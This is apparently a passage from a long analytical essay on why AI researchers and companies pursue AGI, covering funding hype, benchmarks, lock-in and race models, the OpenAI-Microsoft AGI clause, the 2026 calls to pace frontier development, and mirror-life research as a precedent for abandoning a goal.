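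In a paper he describes as theoretical, Belsunces Gonçalves interprets selected public statements by well-known people. He did not interview investors or estimate how much money followed any of the statements, so the paper offers a hypothesis about why people fund AGI rather than evidence that it is true.

Parts of the hypothesis look too strong. Some promises about AGI have dates, so they are quite easy to check. By Belsunces Gonçalves's own account, Shane Legg estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that something similar could arrive as early as 2026. Belsunces Gonçalves describes an "ever-receding technological horizon", but in June 2025 Hassabis was still talking about 2030, only two years later than the date in Legg's 2011 estimate. The theory also counts both optimism and alarm as contributing to the hype, so it is hard to think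 of a statement that would count against it.

He is also inconsistent about whether anyone can build AGI. He first calls its feasibility controversial and later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The recent results on unfamiliar games make the second position harder to defend. The more modest claim that an undefined goal is easier to fund than a defined one is much more plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether AGI is feasible.

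Vague goals also let researchers join in with little effort. Borup and Konrad describe "nanotechnology" as an umbrella term that brought together existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Some scientists found the label both useful and limiting. Many researchers presumably continued their existing work, so a field can appear to adopt a new goal much faster than its members change what they do.

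### How benchmarks carry a goal

The wording of a goal affects which benchmarks people build, and benchmarks help a doctoral student who wants to contribute to AGI decide what to work on this month. Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" and argue that the choice of definition shapes what observers measure, what a company treats as urgent and which problems it can put off.

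The economic, cognitive and learning definitions of AGI have matching tests. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. Google DeepMind has proposed comparing models with people on a range of mental abilities, and Chollet created the ARC tests.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has built a test into his goal for AI. According to Fletcher and Khan, he prefers the term "transformative AI", which arrives once AI passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money. A system passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without realising that it is a machine. Someone working towards Mann's goal would focus on well-paid office jobs and give very little attention to work such as unpaid care.

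Once a benchmark exists, it can steer a field without anyone thinking about the original goal. Authors choose problems where they can show a score. Reviewers, who are often short of time, can quickly see whether a new method beats the old ones. The winning method attracts more users, who write better software for it, which makes it easier to choose for the next project. People who work on something without a benchmark have to explain both their result and why it matters.

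ImageNet is the standard example. Its annual competition asked programs to sort photographs into a thousand categories, more than a hundred of which were breeds of dog. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that got about 15% of the images wrong, counting an image as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The runner-up got about 26% wrong. Within a few years nearly all serious entrants used deep networks. The competition gave a neglected method a fair test, and it also drew many clever people into working on classifying photographs, including those of dogs.

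Abeba Birhane and five colleagues looked for the effects of such incentives in "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022). They read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences line by line and recorded what the authors presented as good about their work. Half the papers were from 2008 and 2009, and half were from 2018 and 2019.

| What the authors did | Share of the 100 papers |
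|---|---|
| Emphasised performance | 96% |
| Emphasised generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Emphasised efficiency | 84% |
| Emphasised novelty | 77% |
| Explained how the project met a social need | 15% |
| Discussed possible harms | 1% |

The share of papers with at least one author from a company also rose, from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later ones.

These numbers are dated, because the newest papers in the sample predate ChatGPT by several years and conferences have since started asking authors about harms. The study also has no comparison group of rejected or little-read papers, so it shows what successful authors said they valued, but not whether those values explain their success. Still, a researcher who read those 100 papers to learn how to get published would reasonably conclude that they should raise a score.

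Researchers also concentrated on the same few tests. Bernard Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a large public record of which datasets machine-learning papers used, and found that more than half of the recorded uses were of datasets produced by twelve institutions. These institutions, mostly elite universities and companies, had therefore set the practical targets for much of the field.

A newer review, "Measuring What Matters" (2025), suggests that many benchmarks represent their goals badly. Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about 16% of the papers behind them used statistical tests to compare models, and many benchmarks set out to measure things like "reasoning", which have no agreed definition. Fletcher and Khan add that benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks in "closed worlds", while AGI implies a machine that can cope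 when goals conflict and information is missing. If so, researchers can work for years on a benchmark built in pursuit of AGI and make less progress towards AGI than the scores suggest.

Dropping benchmarks would probably make this worse, because unknown teams would find it harder to prove themselves, while famous ones could rely on their reputations. The Toronto team, for example, convinced its critics much faster with benchmark results than it could have with an essay.

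### Has AI research become narrower?

If benchmarks and money all favored one goal, AI researchers should study fewer things. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos tested this in "A Narrowing of AI Research?" (2020). They used software to sort AI papers on a popular preprint server by topic, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were.

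"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of topics in AI research had stagnated in recent years, even as the number of papers grew fast. Research involving companies was less diverse than purely academic research and more influential, judging by citations. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on health or the social effects of AI.

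Stagnation isn't the same as narrowing, and the paper's title mentions narrowing only as a question. A field can also concentrate on one method because it works better than the others, as deep learning plainly did on many problems by 2020. Klinger and colleagues worried that the narrowing might be premature, but that depends on what the neglected methods could have achieved, which is very hard to test.

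Nobody seems to have repeated their analysis with data from 2025 or 2026, but other figures suggest that companies have become more important. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Universities remained the main source of highly cited papers. If companies still prefer a narrower range of topics, as they did in 2020, their growing share would narrow the field as a whole, but model counts alone are not enough to establish this.

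None of these studies measured the effect of AGI as a goal. Some of the researchers who specialised in deep learning wanted AGI, while others wanted to sell advertising or publish papers.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

The best estimate of how hard it is to redirect scientists comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded to targeted calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Each call sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, according to his summary of the work for LSE, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). He collected data on the scientists who applied to these calls and to other NIH programmes.

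Scientists should want more money to move further from their familiar work. Myers could estimate how much more by looking at who applied for which grants. His model also assumed that scientists consider who else might apply, since a large grant is less attractive if many others want it.

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the result from an early version of the paper. Shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million per year. Myers called a shift of that size a "qualitatively small difference". The published abstract no longer gives a dollar figure, only "a substantial amount of funding", so the $1 million figure is best treated as a rough guide.

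In the early version, quadrupling a scientist's funding means adding $1 million a year, which implies a starting budget of about $333,000. The NIH would therefore have to offer a biologist with that budget about $1.33 million a year to move her one standard deviation from studying tumours in adults towards studying tumours in children. A call worth $2–3 million could cover the extra $1 million for only two or three such scientists for a single year.

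The NIH does get applications for these calls, probably mostly from scientists who were already close to the topic and needed much less persuading. A targeted call may therefore work more by selecting suitable scientists than by changing unsuitable ones. This can be a good use of money. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

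If AI researchers cost the same to move, shifting 1,000 of them by one standard deviation would take an extra $1 billion a year. The largest technology companies could afford that, but most public funders would struggle to. The resulting change in research topic would be small, perhaps from one kind of language model to another, and much smaller than a change from AGI to medical imaging.

The comparison between biology and AI is loose. A biologist may need new animals, equipment and ethical approval to change topics, but an AI researcher can sometimes start with a new dataset and the same computer, so it could take much less money to get them to switch. But researchers at frontier developers earn a lot, and many of them care about the goal itself, which could raise the amount needed. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) points out that many breakthroughs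 happen when researchers leave their comfort zones, which is a reason to want switching to be inexpensive in any field.

This evidence weakens the case for trying to redirect AI research by renaming its goal. The scientists in the NIH data could read in some detail what the funder wanted, yet most needed a lot of money before they would change direction even slightly. New wording probably does change how researchers describe their projects, because that takes little effort. It may also influence students, who haven't yet spent years specializing in something else.

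### Does the money follow the words?

Everything so far would also fit a simpler explanation, in which wording has hardly any effect. On this view, faster chips and better methods produced impressive results, the results attracted money, and the people spending it adopted "AGI" as a grand name for work they were already doing.

The timing of OpenAI's funding supports this explanation. The company's charter has defined AGI in the same way since 2018, but Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI came in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. A product used all over the world could more easily explain the sudden increase in money than wording that hadn't changed. Belsunces Gonçalves finds it telling that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025 without an agreed definition of AGI, but by then investors could also see its sales.

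Comparisons between organisations support the same conclusion. Ben Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" and has spent decades trying to build it, yet his projects have never had a budget close to OpenAI's. Amodei avoids the term, and investors have given Anthropic tens of billions of dollars. Using the term therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for raising large sums, although Anthropic promises much the same thing when it talks about "powerful AI".

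This explanation is less convincing for the early years. DeepMind found investors around 2010, when it had no product and deep learning had not yet won at ImageNet. In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI, which OpenAI announced as support for building AGI. Those investors had some technical results to go on, but they must have been investing largely in a promise. An ambitious goal may matter most at the beginning, when people have little else to judge.

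There is also good evidence from the stock market that wording can affect where money goes. In "A Rose.com by Any Other Name" (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that took internet-sounding names during the dot-com boom. They reported that these companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The effect did not depend on how much business the company did online. But these buyers were investing during a stock-market bubble, so the finding may not apply to people choosing research programmes.

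In 2024, Hao Peng and colleagues studied tens of thousands of grant applications, including unsuccessful ones, to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Applications with more promotional words, such as "unique" or "groundbreaking", were up to twice as likely to win funding. But they also tended to contain more innovative ideas, and the resulting papers had more impact. The wording may have persuaded reviewers, or scientists with better ideas may have used more promotional words.

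To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change only the wording. A funder could take a set of real proposals and write two versions of each, one presenting the work as a step towards AGI and the other as a solution to a particular problem. It would send each reviewer one version at random. If the AGI versions won more money, the wording must have been the reason. The same design would work with investors.

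Evidence of how framing affects single decisions might not show how it affects a whole field. If every proposal mentions AGI, for example, the word no longer gives anyone an advantage. The best evidence for a field would come from a case where the wording happened to change in some places but not others, for reasons unrelated to recent results. Researchers could then check whether funding and topics changed only where the wording did.

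Trump's order to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" looks a bit like such an accident. It applies only to US federal agencies, so in a few years someone could compare those agencies with funders in other countries. The effect of the wording would be hard to isolate, because American research policy is changing in many other ways.

No published study appears to have run either kind of test for AGI, so the arguments for and against the claim that the goal's wording brought in the money rest mostly on plausible stories. A reasonable guess from a handful of examples is that framing helped the first AGI companies get started and that results have mattered more since.

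### Public computers and the choice of questions

Governments can steer research more forcefully by building the equipment. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that publicly funded infrastructure for AI-driven science may determine which questions scientists ask. His main example is the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. It is meant to connect the supercomputers of 17 national laboratories with AI systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. Nvidia and OpenAI are among its partners.

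The mission's stated goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years. Few people would object to that goal, but it doesn't specify which sciences should become more productive. The list of priorities steers research and money towards areas such as energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security and quantum computing. Jeannot points out that climate science is missing from the list, and attributes this to the views of the administration that designed the programme.

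Jeannot expects topics missing from the priorities to become harder to fund over time, even if nobody forbids research on them. Scientists who work on the priorities will have faster tools, publish more and win more grants, which will make everyone else seem slow. Companies will reinforce this by favouring questions that suit computers and might make money. Jeannot worries about what science would lose, since nobody had planned the discovery of penicillin or the cause of most stomach ulcers.

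Jeannot's essay contains no data on how Genesis has affected research, and the programme is too new for much to exist. Governments have also always had priorities. The NIH issues targeted calls to get scientists to ask particular questions, and it evidently has to pay a lot to do so. Jeannot would reply that infrastructure on this scale is different because it changes how quickly scientists can work on every question, including the ones nobody targeted.

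Some evidence from outside Genesis supports his general worry. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But the range of topics studied shrank by about 4.6% when researchers adopted AI, probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so people who use it move towards those areas. The shrinkage is modest, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

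If Jeannot is right, people who want to change a field's direction should probably spend less time on its mission statement and more on who can use its computers. A later government could add climate science to the list fairly easily, since the Department of Energy's supercomputers have run climate models for years. Rebuilding the teams would take longer, because many of the people who worked on climate questions would have moved on to other work by then.

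## What makes a research goal hard to reverse

Research goals can be hard to reverse even when nobody is especially attached to them. The reasons are similar to why a government can close a research team in a month and then need years to rebuild it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), where he studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A new railway line, for example, does best to copy the gauge of the lines it connects to, even if another gauge would have been better for everyone. Arthur showed that early accidents can lock an economy into an inefficient technology. Nobody can predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not undo the result. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical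 Small Events* (1983), he had already stressed that the outcome can be inefficient even when every individual chooses rationally.

Research goals also become more attractive as more people share them. A researcher who works on a popular goal has more colleagues to learn from, more free software to use, more reviewers who understand the work and more jobs to apply for. A community is locked in when it keeps a goal because its members would lose a lot by leaving it, even if most of them would prefer another.

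### A small model of lock-in

Suppose every researcher in a field works on either an old goal or a new one, and let s be the share working on the old goal. A researcher who stays with the old goal gets a payoff of 4 + 6s, and one who switches gets 6 + 6(1 − s). The new goal is better in itself, since it is worth 6 to someone working on it alone and the old one is worth only 4. The terms 6s and 6(1 − s) represent the benefits of having others work on the same goal.

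| Share on the old goal (s) | Payoff from staying | Payoff from switching | Switching, after a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 67% | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 0% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Each researcher gets 10 if everyone works on the old goal and would get 12 if everyone switched, but a researcher who switched alone would get only 6, so nobody moves. When a share s of the field works on the old goal, the payoff is 4 + 6s for working on the old goal and 12 − 6s for working on the new one. These are equal at s = 2/3. A third of the field would therefore have to move together to reach the tipping point, and if slightly more did, everyone else would do better by following.

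Researchers who change goals may also have to retrain, buy equipment and publish little for a year. If each of them loses 2 this way, the tipping point rises to half the field. The loss also cancels the gain for anyone who looks only one year ahead, because 12 − 2 is 10. Researchers who expect to work for another ten years could count the loss as 0.2 a year, and then only 35% would need to move together. Young researchers have the most years over which to spread the loss, and students who haven't specialised yet lose almost nothing.

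Small subsidies can fail for the reason Arthur gave. If a funder offered a bonus of 3 to anyone who switched, a researcher who switched alone would get only 9, less than 10. But the same bonus would reduce the share of researchers who have to switch together from a third to about 8%. A funder with a limited budget would do better to recruit a group at once than to offer the money to individuals and wait.

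These numbers are made up, and the model leaves out a lot. Every researcher has the same influence in it, whereas in AI a single company with a very large computer can have more influence than a hundred university departments. In the model, everyone also agrees that the new goal is better, but people dispute this in the case of AGI.

### Why a race is different

Two companies might both continue even though each would prefer that both slow down. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by continuing, whether the other slows down (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 1). This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest model of a race.

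People often describe both a locked-in research field and a race between companies as "collective action problems". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a typical definition, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party believes it is in its own interest to defect. Both situations fit this definition, but the incentives differ once everyone else has changed course. A researcher whose colleagues have all moved to the new goal wants to join them, but a company whose rivals have all slowed down still gains by continuing to race.

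This affects which remedies would work. If a learned society could convince its members that 40% of them were about to change goals, the rest would follow out of self-interest, and nobody would need to enforce the change. In a race, each company would learn from the same announcement only that its rivals were about to slow down, which would give it no reason to slow down too.

Companies in a race need an enforceable agreement. In the example above, a penalty of more than 1 for continuing would be enough if inspectors caught every offender. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be more than 2. Anyone who proposes an agreement to limit AI therefore has to explain how inspectors would detect cheating.

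Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes keep an agreement without inspectors, because each can respond to a broken promise by speeding up again. But this threat does little to deter a company that expects its lead to become permanent. Some people think the first developer to automate AI research would gain such a lead. If they are right, developers are especially likely to break their promises to each other.

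Lock-in seems to describe universities better. A lecturer who kept working on AGI after everyone else had left would find fewer students, reviewers and grants, so she would have good reasons to leave too. Academics race each other to publish first, but they would do that under any goal. They may not be very locked in to AGI itself, since most respondents to the AAAI survey didn't put pursuing it directly first. They probably depend more on the methods, software and benchmarks that have developed around large models.

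Frontier developers are mostly in a race. A company whose rivals all gave up AGI could keep going and have the most capable models, and perhaps most of the customers, to itself. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. According to a February 2026 report by Semafor, the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes others would build superintelligence without him.

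### Money already committed

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. Much of this was for AI. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its planned spending to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its to at least $195 billion.

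The equipment a company has already bought makes its next general-purpose model cheaper to train, which gives it a reason to keep pursuing AGI. The money it spent is not in itself a good reason, because the company can't get it back either way. Most of the equipment isn't specific to AGI, since the same chips can run a protein model, a weather forecast or a bank's customer service. A company that changed its goal would therefore lose a lot only if the new goal needed far less computing power, as Aguirre's proposal would. AI chips also age quickly, so if companies stopped buying more, within several years the existing ones would no longer be a reason to pursue AGI.

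Sales have grown quickly too. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported that it was above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so a fast-growing company has earned much less than this figure over the past year.

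This revenue makes the work harder to stop, but it arguably also lets a company drop its stated goal more easily, since a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales could stop mentioning AGI and still have customers. But those customers mostly want more capable general-purpose models, so the company might well keep building the same thing.

Shareholders also have a lot to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to the "AI narrative", and that a record third of American wealth depends on those shares. These figures are only a loose measure of dependence on AI, since several of the companies made large profits from phones, software or advertising long before ChatGPT. Still, a government that forced a sudden halt could reduce the savings of millions of voters. Biologists who turned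 against making "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, had no comparable industry to consider.

Investors may also commit money before they have thought much about the goal. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype makes an opportunity seem about to close, which pushes people to invest quickly. If he is right, investors can pay for data centres before debating what to build in them.

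### The AGI clause

Companies can also write a goal into their contracts, as OpenAI and Microsoft did for several years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the wording changed. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under a clause in their partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Nobody had defined AGI precisely, even though a great deal of money depended on its meaning.

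The $100 billion profit test came from a 2023 agreement, which The Information revealed in 2024. The figure was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was operating at a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The test could therefore have protected Microsoft's rights for many years, however capable the models became.

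Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft also secured rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. But the definition of AGI still mattered, because OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

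The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft apparently stopped mattering in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause is no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

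The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was a weak form of lock-in. It gave both companies a reason to argue about what AGI meant, but it didn't require either of them to pursue AGI, and Microsoft stood to do better the longer AGI took. The two companies could also remove the clause in one negotiation because nobody else had to agree. OpenAI continued to train more capable general-purpose models after the clause was removed, so the clause can't have been what kept it doing so.

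Another part of the October 2025 deal probably constrains OpenAI more. The company agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about twelve times its annualised revenue that year. OpenAI has to pay for this computing power whatever it calls its goal, which gives it a strong reason to keep building products that need a lot of it.

Mission statements can be harder to change than contracts if outsiders have a say. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring in 2025. They had an interest in OpenAI keeping to its charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. But this purpose leaves the company a lot of freedom in what it builds, so a board could probably justify building only medical tools.

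### Careers and identity

In "The Pivot Penalty in Research" (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This supports the idea of a switching cost in the model and helps explain why the medical researchers Myers studied wanted so much money to change topics.

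A few companies pay people who train very large language models far more than most hospitals or schools could pay for the same skills. Many of these employees also own shares in their company. They would need unusually strong reasons to want it to abandon its main goal, and they could easily mistake their financial interest for a belief in that goal.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much power staff can have. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. The dispute wasn't openly about whether to pursue AGI, and the staff had mixed motives, including loyalty and a planned share sale that valued the company at about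 $86 billion. But a future board that tried to give up AGI would face the same problem, because its staff could leave to pursue AGI at another employer.

There is less evidence about the effect of identity alone. Someone who joined a laboratory to build AGI may find it painful to decide the goal was a mistake, but company researchers generally don't repeat their employers' messages. In 2026, many of them also publicly supported having the means to slow down, even though this could have cost them money. Loyalty to AGI therefore seems unlikely to stop them from questioning how their companies pursue it.

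### What happens after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. The study identified 452 eminent American researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It used software to find the 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

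After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, this increase fully offset the decline. The newcomers' papers were also unusually influential. The number among the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers published the same year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

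Most of the newcomers were outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Few of the leading scientists seem to have been in a position to block them through grants or journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess NIH grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous person. The increase was about 13% where the scientist's citations were above the group's median, and about 4% where they were below it.

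When a leading scientist dies, surviving colleagues may also be able to keep newcomers out of the field. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, papers by newcomers did not increase where relatively many collaborators had served on grant panels, but rose by about 14% elsewhere. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a field can keep its direction after its leader dies.

These findings show changes in approach more than in goals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere. They didn't publish more in total, so their new papers seem to have replaced work they would have done in other areas. If something similar happened in AI, the death of a leading researcher might lead to new ways of pursuing AGI without reducing interest in it.

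Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, including those that need very expensive equipment. Frontier AI is such a field, and it also provides a counterexample. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI's dangers, and Bengio and LeCun proposed replacing AGI as a goal, but the largest companies still spent more than ever. Senior scientists may still influence what doctoral students work on, but they don't seem to be the people who keep frontier developers on their present course.

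### Rivalry between states

Governments that might otherwise restrain their companies worry that other countries would overtake them. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, since Chinese developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years.

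They propose an agreement led by the two countries that would apply to everyone. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum to train. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise make more capable models without using more computing power.

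Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by examining supply chains and electricity use. The model of a race implies a need for this kind of enforcement, which would be extremely intrusive. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligence could cause human extinction, acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

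The idea of a race between states also depends on what China wants. In August 2025 its government published an "AI Plus" plan that focused on getting businesses and public services to use AI and put little emphasis on AGI. If Chinese leaders mainly want useful applications, the United States could slow its pursuit of AGI without losing as much as many people fear. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI or superintelligence as an aim, and American officials have to judge what a rival will do years from now. They can start a race even if they are wrong about China's aims, because Chinese officials will respond to what the United States does.

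### The 2026 calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, many of the people building frontier models asked for a way to stop racing. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of leading companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

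The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research and that progress would then be too fast for people to control. Axios reports that they said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

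Amodei went further in September with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the general argument and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

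None of these proposals would change the goal. As The Decoder points out, the July statement calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or even a pause. Both someone who wants AGI as soon as it is safe and someone who hopes nobody ever builds AGI could sign it. This probably helped the organisers collect signatures, since the signatories disagree about much else. OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted some work in 2026, but a company that trains the same system more slowly still aims to build it.

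A delay of decades, unlike one of a few months, could affect the goal indirectly. If an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose lasted that long, a generation of students would specialise in something else, and companies would replace their chips with ones suited to other work. Some of the forces that now favour AGI would then favour whatever people had been doing instead.

The US government has so far declined to help in the way the signatories wanted. Some politicians support them, including Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). But President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News), and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press).

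That same day Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An announcement of shared intentions could help a locked-in community change its goal, but competing companies can go back on it whenever they find that profitable. The United States and China also agreed in September to start a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. They might eventually negotiate enforceable terms, but they haven't yet.

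### Perhaps most participants still want AGI

A community might keep a goal simply because its members prefer it. Suppose that in the model, a researcher who switches gets 3 + 6(1 − s) instead of 6 + 6(1 − s). If everyone switched, each researcher would get 9, which is less than the 10 they get now. They would be right to stay, and no announcement or agreement would help them. But an outsider would see the same thing as in the locked-in field, with everybody working on the old goal and nobody leaving.

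This explanation fits the frontier developers fairly well. Their founders chose to pursue AGI before they had much money or competition, and most of their staff joined knowing what the company was for. Altman and Amodei have written at length about the good that very capable AI could do, and they ask for more time to build it safely. Company leaders also have a reason to exaggerate the pressure from rivals. "We would slow down if the others did" sounds much better than "we want to do this", and nobody can check the claim while the others are still going.

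It fits university researchers less well, though the evidence is limited. The AAAI survey doesn't make clear how many of its mostly academic respondents wanted AGI.

A survey could separate these explanations by asking researchers whether they would drop AGI as a goal if nobody else did, if a third of their field did, and if everyone did. People who answered no each time would simply want AGI. People who would leave only once enough others had left would be locked in, and an organiser could collect promises from them that took effect only when a third of the field had signed.

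Executives would be harder to survey because they have more reason to give a flattering answer, so their response to a real proposal would be better evidence. If a government proposed a limit on AGI development, and executives believed inspections would hold their rivals to it, those who felt trapped in a race should support it. Those who had asked for coordination but lobbied against the limit would probably just want to build AGI.

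## Research communities that gave up or changed a goal

Biologists gave up the goal of creating mirror life in about three years, before anyone had built it and without an accident prompting them. This is the best recent evidence that researchers can drop an ambitious goal because they think it is too dangerous. Nanotechnologists and AI researchers have also moved away from famous goals, though for other reasons. Philip Agre tried to change the aims of AI from inside the field in the 1980s and mostly failed.

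### What mirror bacteria are

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Both forms contain the same atoms in the same order, but neither fits exactly over the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things nearly always use only one form of each molecule. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars, and nobody knows why. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic bacterium whose molecules all had the opposite handedness.

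Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, and the molecules of mirror bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. In an article for Think Global Health, two of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria explain that people, animals and possibly plants might therefore fail to fight them off. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria would probably struggle to attack mirror bacteria too. A population in soil or water could then keep infecting many species.

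Most antibiotics are also chiral, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a 2026 meeting on the subject. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but they would work much less well without help from a patient's immune system.

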